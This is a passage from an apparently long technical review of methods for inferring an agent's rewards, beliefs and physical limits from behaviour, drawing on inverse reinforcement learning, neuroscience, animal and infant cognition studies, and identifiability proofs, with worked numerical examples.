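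In one check, a model fitted to each player's own rounds matched the one fitted to the pooled rounds of earlier players. This suggests that the cause is something people have in common, but that could be slow reactions or poor intuitions about physics.

### When the reward is unknown too

All these results depend on training tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues say in a footnote that the algorithm could in principle work without such tasks, but that learning the correct internal dynamics is then usually too difficult. They also kept their models of belief small in the continuous tasks, and say that larger models would need better ways to rule out wrong answers.

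Models of reward have grown much larger. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travelers' route preferences, which its developers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had already set out the problem with everything unknown. Their method, SERD, has separate parameters for the reward $r$, the internal dynamics $\hat T$ and the true dynamics $T$. Leaving aside the starting state, the log-likelihood of a record with actions is

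$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi_{r,\hat T}(a_t \mid s_t) + \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

SERD adjusts all the parameters together to maximize this, but the two terms share no parameters. The outcomes of the actions affect only the estimate of $T$, so the choices alone have to determine both the reward and the beliefs. Estimating everything at once therefore leaves the same problem as with the guests at the library door.

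In their experiments, Herman and colleagues avoided the problem by setting $\hat T = T$. Both terms then depend on the same dynamics, so the demonstrator's choices help estimate transitions that are missing from the record. For example, if a walker who knows the area takes a long way around a forest, the detour is evidence that the forest is hard to cross, even if the record contains no steps inside it.

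They tested this on a grid made from a satellite image. A simulated agent moved in the direction it intended 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in the forest. The observer had to estimate 45 parameters for the dynamics and two for the reward: one for the brightness of the ground (roads were bright) and one for the goal.

SERD needed far fewer demonstrations than a method that first estimated the dynamics from the observed moves and then estimated the reward. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately, and the advantage carried over to a second map. SERD is a good way to learn more from a small number of demonstrations, but only if the agent isn't mistaken about the terrain.

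Reddy and colleagues also tried a version of SERD that let the demonstrator's beliefs differ from the true dynamics. On the grid with mixed-up buttons, this version found rewards that were better than random but much worse than those from their own method, which had the advantage of learning the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists often need to estimate rewards and beliefs together, because animals can't report either. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an animal acts optimally under its own model of the world, which may be wrong. They also allow for an animal that can't see everything that matters and must track probabilities.

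One example is a task with two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a color on the box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. An animal can walk between the boxes, rest, or press a button to open a box. It understands how the task works but may be wrong about the numbers, such as how often food appears. The observer has to estimate the numbers the animal assumes and how much it minds walking and pressing.

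Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent with errors of their choosing. In the first box, food really appeared with probability 0.15 per step and disappeared with probability 0.05. The agent assumed 0.20 and 0.10. If $g$ is the probability of appearing and $e$ the probability of disappearing, the chance that an emptied box contains food $t$ steps later (ignoring the colors) is

$$\frac{g}{g+e}\Big(1 - (1-g-e)^t\Big).$$

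| Steps since the agent emptied the box | True chance of food | Chance in the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 37% | 44% |
| 10 | 67% | 65% |
| Very many | 75% | 67% |

The agent is too optimistic soon after emptying the box and too pessimistic later. If it instead disliked pressing the button more than usual, the immediate value of a press would fall by the same amount after any wait. The timing of the presses therefore helps an observer distinguish a wrong belief from an unusual dislike of pressing.

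Wu and colleagues approximately recovered a simulated agent's beliefs and costs from 5,000 steps of its actions and observations. Beliefs and costs could still partly offset each other, because an agent that expects more food but also dislikes pressing more may press about as often as one that expects less food and dislikes pressing less. A second simulated agent with the estimated parameters behaved much like the original.

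The method works partly because the observer knows the form of the task and has only a few numbers to estimate. But an animal might assume a different form, such as one in which the two boxes always fill up together. Wu and colleagues say the method can test for such superstitions, but only if the observer includes them in the model.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to continuous movement. Its simulated agent steers through a virtual landscape toward a "firefly" that blinks briefly and disappears. The agent has to use the motion of the ground's texture to judge how far it has gone.

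Kwon and colleagues trained a neural network to act well under a range of possible beliefs and rewards. They then searched that range for the values that best explained the agent's movements. With 500 recorded trajectories, the estimates closely matched the agent's true values.

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) combined inverse rational control with an analysis of neural activity. According to a seminar abstract by Pitkow, the researchers demonstrated the approach by training an artificial neural network to forage and then analyzing its behavior. Such tests are useful because researchers can inspect an artificial forager in ways they can't inspect an animal, but they don't show whether an animal's beliefs have the form the method assumes.

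Experiments with freely moving macaques support part of that assumption. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* found that monkeys chose when and where to forage partly because they understood that waiting longer improves the chance of food. In 2026, *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* independently varied the timing of food and the reliability of the cues, and found that timing, uncertainty and the cost of acting all affected the animals' choices.

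### Methods that leave the beliefs open

Some recent work infers rewards without estimating the demonstrator's internal dynamics. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer rewards directly from behavior, using examples labeled with the rewards behind them. The behavior can be arbitrarily suboptimal, and the observer does not have to describe the mistakes in advance. But the method needs many labeled examples, and these must come from the same kind of demonstrators as the later cases, making the same kinds of mistakes.

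*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in a new situation when its model of the world remains uncertain. This is like giving a range for the share of guests who would choose the library after reading the sign. The paper uses structural causal models, which describe how variables affect one another and can represent more kinds of belief than the dynamics of a Markov decision process can.

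*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who acts under several dynamics and may be slightly mistaken about the objective. It assumes the expert is soft-optimal for a single reward, close to the true one, under all the dynamics. This also covers an expert who is more random than the observer assumes, because extra randomness has the same effect as scaling down every reward by the same factor.

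A single reward usually can't explain how people act both before and after a false belief about the dynamics is corrected. For example, the guests who thought the library door stuck acted as if the library were worth 0.8, but would act as if it were worth 4.0 after reading that the door always opens.

### Monkeys steering a cursor

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, found evidence of mistaken internal dynamics in real animals. They recorded tens of neurons in the motor cortex of each of two monkeys and used this activity to move a cursor on a screen. If $x_t$ is the cursor's position and velocity and $u_t$ is the neural activity, the cursor followed

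$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t + b.$$

Golub and colleagues chose $A$, $B$ and $b$, so they knew the true dynamics exactly. They assumed the monkey predicted the cursor's movement with the same formula but with its own values $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde b$.

Golub and colleagues also knew the goal, which was to move the cursor to a visible target. Visual information took 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's recorded activity and 133 to affect the other's, so each monkey had to predict the cursor's current position. The researchers assumed that each monkey always aimed straight at the target from that predicted position, and estimated the internal model of the cursor's dynamics that best fitted this assumption.

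The monkeys reached the target on nearly every trial, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout route. According to the estimated internal dynamics, the monkeys' neural commands pointed much closer to the target even on those trials. Golub and colleagues found that the mismatch between the internal dynamics and the real ones explained about 65% of the cursor's errors in direction (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other) on trials they had not used to estimate the internal dynamics.

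This conclusion depends on the assumption about aiming, because a monkey that deliberately took a curved route would also appear mistaken about the cursor. Random variation in the neurons is a less likely explanation. In simulations where the monkey's internal dynamics were correct but its commands were noisy, the estimated internal dynamics made the errors larger instead of smaller.

The neural recordings were essential. When Golub and colleagues fitted the internal dynamics to the cursor's movements alone, the errors stayed about the same or grew. A hypothetical case with two neurons shows why. Suppose the cursor's speed is really $u_1 + u_2$, but the monkey believes it is $2u_1$ and wants a speed of 2. The monkey then always sets $u_1$ to 1 and lets $u_2$ vary.

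| Activity $(u_1, u_2)$ | Real speed | Speed the monkey expects |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |

The cursor looks erratic to an observer who sees only the middle column. The neural recordings show that $u_1$ never changes, which suggests that the monkey is acting consistently on a mistaken model of the cursor.

Golub and colleagues ran a similar test on the real data. They shuffled the part of the neural activity that had no effect on the cursor, which left the cursor's movements unchanged. The internal dynamics they estimated from the shuffled data no longer explained the errors.

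### The likelihood without actions

All the methods above use recorded actions or control signals. If the record contains only states, the observer has to allow for every action that could have produced each move. Summing over the actions in Herman and colleagues' likelihood gives

$$\sum_t \log \sum_a \pi_{r,\hat T}(a \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a).$$

When the actions are known, the log-likelihood of a trajectory splits into a term for the agent's choices and a term for the true dynamics. In the method of Kwon and colleagues, the dynamics term doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, so it drops out of the estimate. When only states are observed, the sum over possible actions is inside the logarithm, and the two terms no longer separate. An error in the assumed dynamics then leads to an error in the inferred choices, and so in the inferred beliefs.

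If $T$ is unknown, the observer has only the observed transition law and can't separate the choices from the dynamics. If $T$ is known, whether the observer can separate them depends on how distinct the actions' effects are. On Reddy and colleagues' grid, each button always moves the user to a different neighboring square, so an observer can infer the button from the move. The arrow keys that push the point mass can be inferred in the same way. In both tasks, an observer who knew the true dynamics could recover the mistaken beliefs without a record of the key presses.

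The canoe at the fork is an intermediate case. Suppose the observer knows that a prize makes the left channel worth 2 more to the woman than the right, and that she chooses soft-optimally with $\lambda = 1$. She has two strokes and doesn't revise her beliefs about what they do. The table shows how often she would go left when the strokes' actual effects differ clearly and when they are nearly the same.

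| Her belief about the chance of going left with strokes 1 and 2 | How often she uses stroke 1 | Trips left if the true chances are 90% and 50% | Trips left if they are 71% and 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 69% | 78% | 70.4% |
| The same for both | 50% | 70% | 70.0% |
| 50% and 90% | 31% | 62% | 69.6% |

Separating the first two rows by two standard errors takes about 145 trips when the strokes are clearly different and about 58,000 when they are nearly identical. The actions would be equally informative in both cases, because her choice of stroke depends on what she believes, not on what the strokes really do.

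The observer can recover the policy exactly from unlimited data only if the actions' effects are linearly independent, meaning that no action's outcome probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. A third stroke that takes her left 70% of the time would break this condition, because using it on every trip would look the same as using the 90% and 50% strokes equally often. The cursor breaks the condition too, because many patterns of neural activity produce the same movement.

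Missing actions cause a further difficulty when the agent remembers what it has done. If a log omits the forager's button presses, the observer may not know that the forager has just found a box empty, and so can't work out what the forager believes at the next step. The sum over possible actions then has to cover whole sequences instead of single steps.

Even when actions are distinct and the dynamics are known, the observer can infer beliefs only if the goal is known. For example, if a woman's strokes are clearly different and her canoe goes left on 70% of trips, she may think that her strokes make no difference, or she may know how to steer and not care where she ends up.

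## How do people and animals tell unwilling from unable?

People often judge from a few seconds of movement what someone wants and what is stopping her, even though they can't see her beliefs or the commands her brain sends to her muscles. Apes and infants seem to make some of the same judgments. Psychologists test this by having an adult who is either unwilling or unable to hand over something the subject wants.

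### Food that doesn't arrive

Call, Hare and colleagues, in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004), tested whether chimpanzees can tell unwilling from unable. A man repeatedly passed food through a glass panel, but on some trials he kept it. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, describes how he and his co-workers staged these failures. When unwilling, the man stared at the food, ate it himself or teased the ape with it. Each of these acts had two "unable" versions, in which the food and the man's gaze moved in much the same way. In the versions matched to teasing, he either dropped the food so that it rolled back to him or tried in vain to force it through a small hole.

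The chimpanzees had no training for the task. They produced more behaviors and left the testing station earlier when the man was unwilling than when he was unable. Tomasello argues that they must have understood his goal, because the unwilling versions looked very different from one another, while each looked fairly similar to its unable counterpart. A single visual cue is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. But the chimpanzees might have learned from their keepers that people who fumble usually hand over the food in the end, which alone would be a reason to wait.

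Human infants react similarly when the reward is a toy. Nine-month-olds are more impatient with an adult who teases them with it than with one who accidentally drops it, but six-month-olds show no such difference.

Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, added a third condition, distraction, in a study of Tonkean macaques. The actor was unwilling to give the food, unable to because of a physical barrier, or distracted by handling a pebble. After learning of errors in their statistics, they published a new analysis in a *Correction* (2019). The 15 monkeys tried to grab food from the actor's hand more often when she was unwilling, and begged more often when she was distracted or unable.

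The grabbing is weak evidence that the monkeys understood her goal. A barrier that stops a person from passing food may also stop a monkey from taking it, and a distracted actor was holding a pebble. The begging is harder to explain this way. It also suggests that the monkeys weren't just sorting people by whether they could hand over the food, because the distracted actor could have.

Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, used automatic three-dimensional tracking to measure how dogs moved in this kind of test. In two preregistered experiments, the dogs were more impatient with a person who teased them than with one who seemed willing but unable.

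When an animal fails such a test, researchers also have to ask whether the animal was unwilling or unable. Yamamoto (2021), in *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, warns against concluding that animals can't do something just because they don't do it, and gives examples of social behaviors that chimpanzees have the cognitive basis for but don't perform in daily life.

### The same movement in a different setting

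In the experiments above, the actor's movements differed at least slightly between conditions. Tomasello also describes two experiments in which the movements were identical and only the preceding events differed.

In the first experiment, a person twirled a piece of metal on top of a box that contained food. Some apes had earlier seen him handle the latches on other boxes and then open them. Others had seen him handle the latches without opening anything, and then take food from his pocket. The first group tended to wait longer, presumably because they thought he was trying to open the box.

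In the second, a man sat on a stool feeding a chimpanzee, with another bucket of food some meters away. When he stood up and turned toward the bucket, the chimpanzee usually rushed there ahead of him. But if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from that direction, or someone had thrown him a clipboard that landed short, the chimpanzee stayed where it was for longer.

*Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* separates intentions that guide a movement in progress from intentions formed beforehand. A dropped grape is evidence about the first kind. The man getting up from his stool hasn't yet done anything that distinguishes his possible goals, so the chimpanzee must rely on what came before.

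### Touching a lamp with the forehead

Someone may move in an unusual way because she prefers to or because she has no alternative. A 2002 experiment tested whether 14-month-old infants take this into account. A woman leaned forward and switched on a light-box by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free when 13 of the infants watched, but for 14 others she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, the infants had the box in front of them.

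| The woman's hands | Infants who used their foreheads |
|---|---|
| Free | 69% |
| Holding the blanket | 21% |

The experimenters argued that the infants looked for a reason for the odd movement. If the woman's hands were free, the infants could infer that touching the box with her head had some advantage and was worth copying. If she was using her hands to hold the blanket, that explained the movement, and the infants, whose own hands were free, could ignore it. Similarly, learning that the wind was blowing the duck toward bank A makes its landings there weaker evidence that it likes A. All the infants touched the box with their hands at some point, so those who used their heads did so in addition to the obvious method.

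A simpler explanation is that a woman wrapped in a blanket is distracting. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a 2012 study that repeated the experiment with two additions. When the researchers put two red smiley faces on the table, far fewer infants copied the woman whose hands were free. When infants had five minutes to get used to the blanket first, about 70% copied the woman whose hands were occupied. If they had been reasoning about her hands, seeing the blanket for longer should, if anything, have made them copy her less.

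These results seriously weaken the original interpretation. A defender could say that the warm-up showed the infants that she could easily put the blanket down, but that doesn't explain the result with the smileys.

Tomasello reports a similar result with chimpanzees raised by humans. They copied a person who turned on a light with his foot, but not if his hands were occupied. In a related test, a person chose between tools, and sometimes one was out of his reach. Of the four great ape species, only orangutans took this into account when they chose a tool themselves. The person's full hands may distract chimpanzees too, so the tool test is probably better evidence, though only for orangutans.

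### A student looking for lunch

Adults can rate what they think someone wants and believes, which allows a more precise test. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed that people infer goals by working backwards from a model of how a rational agent plans. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended this to beliefs. The fullest test is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017).

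Their participants watched a triangle, representing a student, move around a simple map. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. In one animation the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. The Mexican truck never appeared on the screen, but participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

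The model treats the student as a planner with incomplete information. Let $s$ be the situation, $o$ what the student sees, $b_0$ and $b_1$ his beliefs before and after seeing it, $d$ his desires and $a$ what he does next. For a single step, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(b_0,b_1,d,o,s \mid a) \;\propto\; \Pr(a \mid b_1,d)\,\Pr(b_1 \mid o,b_0)\,\Pr(o \mid s)\,\Pr(b_0,d,s).$$

The first factor on the right is a soft-optimal planner with a small penalty for every step. $\Pr(b_1 \mid o,b_0)$ describes how the student revises his beliefs, and the next-to-last factor describes what he can see from where he is standing. The last factor is how plausible the observer finds each combination of beliefs, desires and situation before the student moves. To invert the planner, the observer works out how the student would probably walk under each combination of beliefs and desires, and favors the combinations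 that make his actual path likely.

Consider a smaller version with invented numbers. The student's favorite meal is worth 4 to him, his second choice 2 and his last choice 0. Walking around the building to look lowers his utility by 1, and he knows that either the Mexican or the Lebanese truck is on the other side. He first decides whether to look, expecting that if he does, he will eat at the better of the two trucks he has seen. When he finds the Lebanese truck, he decides whether to go back. Both choices are soft-optimal with $\lambda = 1$, and the observer initially considers the four explanations equally likely.

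| His order of preference | His belief that the Mexican truck is there | Chance that he looks | Chance that he then turns back | Chance of the whole path | Probability of this explanation after seeing the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 80% | 65% | 88% | 57% | 48% |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 10% | 31% | 88% | 27% | 23% |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | 20% | 65% | 12% | 8% | 7% |
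| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | Any | 27% | 98% | 26% | 22% |

Going to look suggests that he hoped for something better than Korean food, and turning back suggests that the Lebanese truck didn't offer it. The first explanation fits best because it makes both choices likely.

### How well the model predicted the ratings

In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 animations. In the second, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for a food cart. The participants knew which carts she preferred and had to judge where each of the three carts stood.

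Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the agent already knew where everything was. Another assumed that walking took no effort. The third had no planner and predicted the ratings from cues such as whether the agent was moving toward a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings on animations not used to fit the model. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match.

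| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either false beliefs or the effort of walking from the model made its predictions of beliefs useless and its predictions of desires noticeably worse. If walking takes no effort, the student needs no particular reason to walk around the building, so the trip reveals little about what the student hoped to find.

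The movement-cue model predicted beliefs about as well as the full model did, but Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed the variation within them. It also needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, whereas the full model used the same principles in both. The second experiment is therefore the stronger evidence that people reason about plans.

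It also contained a version of the unwilling-or-unable problem, because a cart could be closed. Suppose the agent looks at the north spot, leaves and stops at the cart in the west. Her favorite cart is probably the one in the west, but it might be the one in the north, and she settled for her second choice because it was closed. Both the participants and the model allowed for this possibility.

### What the observers knew in advance

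The participants saw a map with the walls marked, and in the first experiment the display also showed which parts of the map the agent could see. They knew the possible goals, and a training stage taught them how the displays worked. The model had the same map and lines of sight, and it assumed that the agent planned well and that its desires stayed the same. Baker and colleagues left out five of their original 78 animations because the paths weren't consistent with a rational agent.

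Observers in each experiment also knew part of the answer already. In the first, they knew where the trucks were and inferred desires and beliefs. In the second, they knew the agent's preferences and inferred where the carts were. No observer had to infer the preferences, the beliefs and the layout of the walls all from a path alone.

The student's beliefs were about where the food trucks were. If he believes the Mexican truck is behind the building, he expects walking there to lead him to it, so the belief is part of his internal dynamics. But he was never wrong about how walking works, whereas the lunar lander players may have been wrong about how their thrusters worked.

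### Which cues would survive in a log of states?

The model's formal inputs are the agent's successive positions and the state of the world. The positions reveal the actions, as on the grid with the mixed-up buttons, so omitting the actions loses almost no information, but the model would lose a great deal without the map.

| Cue | What the log would have to include |
|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Posture, grip and the movement of objects, several times a second |
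| Visible obstacles | A map of walls and barriers, or whether someone's hands are full |
| Detours | The path, a map and the cost of each step |
| What the agent could see | Its position, the walls and the direction of its gaze |
| Earlier events | A long enough history, including sounds and other people |

Failed attempts are the cue most easily lost when only states are recorded. A log of the grape's position could show it moving toward the chimpanzee and back whether the man was teasing or clumsy. To tell these apart, an observer would need to know whether his fingers slipped. A log of people's positions wouldn't include the grape.

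Some attempts leave traces. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) models how people infer mental states from what someone leaves behind, as when an open door suggests that she left in a hurry. Similarly, scratches around a lock suggest that someone tried to get in. An observer could use the scratches if the record includes the state of the door as well as people's positions.

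A log of positions records a detour, but the observer needs a map to recognize it. Suppose a man takes 30 steps to reach a café. If a wall makes that the shortest route, his path shows only that he wanted to get there. But if the ground is open and 12 steps would have been enough, the observer also has to explain why he took the other 18.

Lines of sight matter just as much. If the student could have seen the far parking spot from his office, he would have known before setting out that the Lebanese truck was there. With the numbers above, the chance of his path would be 24% if he likes Mexican food best and 26% if he likes Korean food best. The path would barely distinguish the two preferences, and it would no longer be evidence of a false belief. The model gave the agent a view in all directions, so its position and the walls determined what it could see, but a real student might miss a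 truck in plain view because he is looking at his phone.

### Agreeing with a model and being right

These correlations measure how closely people's ratings matched the model, not whether people were right about the student. The student was fictional, and Baker and colleagues made his paths by combining starting points, maps and routes. The ratings could match the model perfectly even if both would be wrong about real students.

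Baker and colleagues suggest that people may judge someone walking toward food both rationally and accurately, since people probably plan such walks well. They also suggest that people may assume too much rationality in other situations. A tourist who walks around the building because he is lost would then look like a student craving tacos. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that an observer has to assume something about how the agent plans, but that assumption can be false even if other observers share it.

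A related weakness of the animal experiments is that the experimenters knew the correct answer only because they had scripted the behavior. The "clumsy" man dropped the food on purpose, and the woman with the blanket wasn't cold. The chimpanzees' patience with the man shows that they responded to signs of inability, but these signs were misleading.

To measure accuracy, researchers would need real people whose preferences and beliefs they had recorded separately. Before students left the office, researchers could ask them to rank the trucks and guess what was behind the building, then show other people only the paths the students took. They could also lock some of the doors without telling the observers, to see how often the observers mistake a locked door for a lack of interest.

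## What further observations would separate goals, beliefs and limits?

If one record isn't enough to tell goals, beliefs and limits apart, an observer can watch several people in the same surroundings and look for differences that only their choices could cause. The observer can also watch one person before and after the surroundings change. Researchers have proved that both methods can work, under assumptions that can fail in ordinary situations, such as when a door is locked.

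### Several demonstrators in one world

If a television changes channel equally often whoever is watching, it is probably doing so by itself. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, those viewers are probably using a remote control. Schur turned this idea into a theorem. The observer has pairs of successive states and knows which demonstrator produced each pair, but has no record of the actions. The theorem requires the following:

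- All the demonstrators face the same dynamics.
- Who the demonstrator is affects the next state only through the action she takes.
- The next state depends only on the present state and the action.
- The observer knows the number of actions, $k$, and has records from at least $k$ demonstrators.
- The actions' effects are linearly independent in every state.
- The demonstrators' policies are sufficiently diverse.

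For each state, the observable $P$ and the policy matrix $\Pi$ now have one column per demonstrator. The equation $P = T\,\Pi$ still holds, and we can still rewrite it as $P = (TS^{-1})(S\,\Pi)$ for an invertible matrix $S$. But $S$ must now turn every demonstrator's policy into valid probabilities, which rules out many more choices of $S$.

Schur chooses among the rest by taking the dynamics with the smallest $\det(T^\top T)$, the squared volume that the columns of $T$ span, which is small when the actions have similar effects. He proves that under his assumptions only the true dynamics and policies reach the minimum, except that the actions may be named differently. Replacing $T$ by $TS$ multiplies the volume by $|\det S|$, and if the policies are diverse enough, that factor is above 1 unless $S$ only renames the actions. The proof builds on a result in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative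 Matrix Factorization* (2017) about splitting a table of numbers into two factors.

Schur calls the minimum-volume rule conservative because it gives the actions no more power than the differences between demonstrators require. He also proposes a way to train neural networks with it but reports no experiments.

### The 90/20 test

A small example shows how much depends on the diversity condition. Suppose two women canoe down the same forked river, and both steer perfectly. One stroke always leads to channel A and the other always leads to B. The first woman takes A on 90% of trips and the second on 20%. Here are two ways to factor their record:

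$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first explanation is true. In the second, the strokes are unreliable, and each woman sticks to her own stroke. One stroke leads to A on 90% of trips and the other on 20%. The determinant of $T$ is 1 in the first explanation and 0.7 in the second, so the squared volumes are 1 and 0.49, and the minimum-volume rule wrongly picks the second. No pair of strokes that fits the women's results has a smaller volume, because those results are averages of what the strokes do, so the strokes must lie at least as far apart as the results.

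The rule also distorts the women's preferences. If they choose soft-optimally with $\lambda = 1$ and care only about which channel they end up in, a woman who never uses one of two strokes must have an infinitely strong preference.

| Trips to A (first and second woman) | True worth of A minus worth of B | What the minimum-volume rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 2.2 and −1.4 | Unlimited preference for A; unlimited preference for B |
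| 90% and 60% | 2.2 and 0.4 | Unlimited preference for A; unlimited preference for B |

In the last row, the second woman slightly prefers A, but the rule implies that she overwhelmingly prefers B because she goes to A less often than the first woman does.

This bias follows from the rule itself, because minimizing the volume of one factor is equivalent to maximizing the volume of the other, as *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) notes. In the test, the determinant of the strokes falls from 1 to 0.7 as that of the policies rises from 0.7 to 1. A rule that gives a low estimate of what actions can do therefore gives a high estimate of how much people differ.

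### How diverse the demonstrators have to be

The example doesn't contradict Schur's theorem, because the two women don't meet the diversity condition. Think of each demonstrator's policy as a point $x$ whose coordinates are her probabilities for the $k$ actions. The condition, called sufficient scattering, requires that adding up the demonstrators' points, with any non-negative weights, can produce every $x$ that satisfies

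$$x_1 + \dots + x_k \;\ge\; \sqrt{k-1}\,\sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_k^2}.$$

A second, milder requirement rules out some borderline cases. With two actions, squaring both sides leaves $2x_1x_2 \ge 0$, which holds for every pair of non-negative numbers. The demonstrators' points must therefore generate the whole quadrant, so they must include $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, meaning that one demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the second.

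With three or more actions, no demonstrator has to take the same action every time. For three actions, six demonstrators are enough if each never takes one of the actions and splits her choices 3 to 1 between the other two, each in a different way. However, *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states that the condition requires zeros, which here means that with $k$ actions, each action must have at least $k-1$ demonstrators who never take it.

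Soft-optimal demonstrators take every action with some positive probability, so they never meet the condition, however much they differ. Schur's informal explanation of the condition is that demonstrators place meaningfully different weights on the actions, but this also describes the two canoeists. Strictly optimal demonstrators can meet the condition if every action is the favorite of at least one demonstrator. Their choices then show which action each likes best, but little about how strongly.

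If the women took A on 99% and 1% of trips, the rule would return strokes that lead there 99% and 1% of the time. This estimate of the river would be almost right, but the estimated difference in preferences would still be unlimited, when the true difference is 4.6.

Dropping the volume rule and keeping every answer that fits may be safer. For two actions, *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) gives the exact condition for the two factors to be unique without such a rule. One demonstrator must use only the first action and another only the second, and each action must have a next state that the other never leads to. The canoeists meet the second requirement but not the first, so a range of answers remains. One stroke could lead to A between 90% and 100% of the time, and the other between 0% and 20%.

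Throughout this range, the first woman prefers A by at least 2.2 and the second prefers B by at least 1.4. With only one canoeist's log, the observer couldn't tell whether she preferred A or B. Adding the log of a second canoeist who usually goes the other way settles this for both women, as long as the observer knows that there are two strokes and that they work equally well for both. If the second woman took A on 60% of trips, the observer still couldn't tell which she preferred.

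### Demonstrators with different bodies

The assumption that a demonstrator's identity matters only through its action fails when demonstrators have different physical limits. Suppose a museum has a gallery at the top of a staircase, which guided groups always climb and wheelchair users never do. An observer who applies the method to these records will find two reliable actions, going up and staying down, and conclude that wheelchair users always choose to stay down. The observer would then predict that installing a lift would change nothing.

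The diversity condition makes this mistake harder to notice. It requires demonstrators who never take certain actions, and people who are unable to take an action also never take it, so the museum's record looks like an ideal case for the theorem.

The record can sometimes show that the demonstrators don't share the same actions. If they all share the same $k$ actions, the matrix $P$ has a rank of at most $k$, meaning all its columns are linear combinations of $k$ of them. A demonstrator with a different body may add a column that raises the rank above $k$. But when there are only two possible next states, the rank can't exceed 2, so a record with two actions always passes this check.

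An observer who knows which visitors use wheelchairs can analyze those visitors separately. All of them stay downstairs, so their records don't differ, and the method correctly draws no conclusion about whether they would like to see the gallery.

False beliefs don't break the assumption, because a belief affects the next state only through what the person decides to do. But the theorem doesn't reveal false beliefs, so it doesn't solve the problem of the guests at the library door.

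### One demonstrator in two worlds

The observer could also watch the same person, or people with the same goals, under different dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The demonstrator must be soft-optimal for the same reward in both, and the observer must know both policies and both sets of dynamics. The environments must also differ enough, in a sense that the example of the man in the hall and the room can illustrate.

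In the demonstrator's first environment, the door always opened. Potential shaping, with any function $\Phi$ of the two states, changed the reward without changing his behavior. Suppose the door now jams from the hall side, opening on only half his tries, and he knows this. A wrong reward function over states and actions can fit his behavior in both environments only if it differs from the true one by potential shaping in each, with $\Phi$ in the first and a possibly different function $\tilde\Phi$ in the second.

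1. Staying in the hall adds $(\gamma - 1)\Phi(\text{hall})$ to the reward in the first environment and $(\gamma - 1)\tilde\Phi(\text{hall})$ in the second. The reward is the same in both, so $\Phi$ and $\tilde\Phi$ agree on the hall. By the same reasoning, they agree on the room.
2. Trying to cross from the hall adds $\gamma\Phi(\text{room}) - \Phi(\text{hall})$ in the first environment. In the second, it adds $\gamma\big[\tfrac12\Phi(\text{room}) + \tfrac12\Phi(\text{hall})\big] - \Phi(\text{hall})$.
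3. These are equal only if $\Phi(\text{room}) = \Phi(\text{hall})$.

A single jammed door removes the ambiguity that no amount of data from the first environment could, leaving only a constant undetermined. A difference in how far ahead the demonstrator looks can remove the same ambiguity as a difference in dynamics, because the proof also covers agents with different discount factors.

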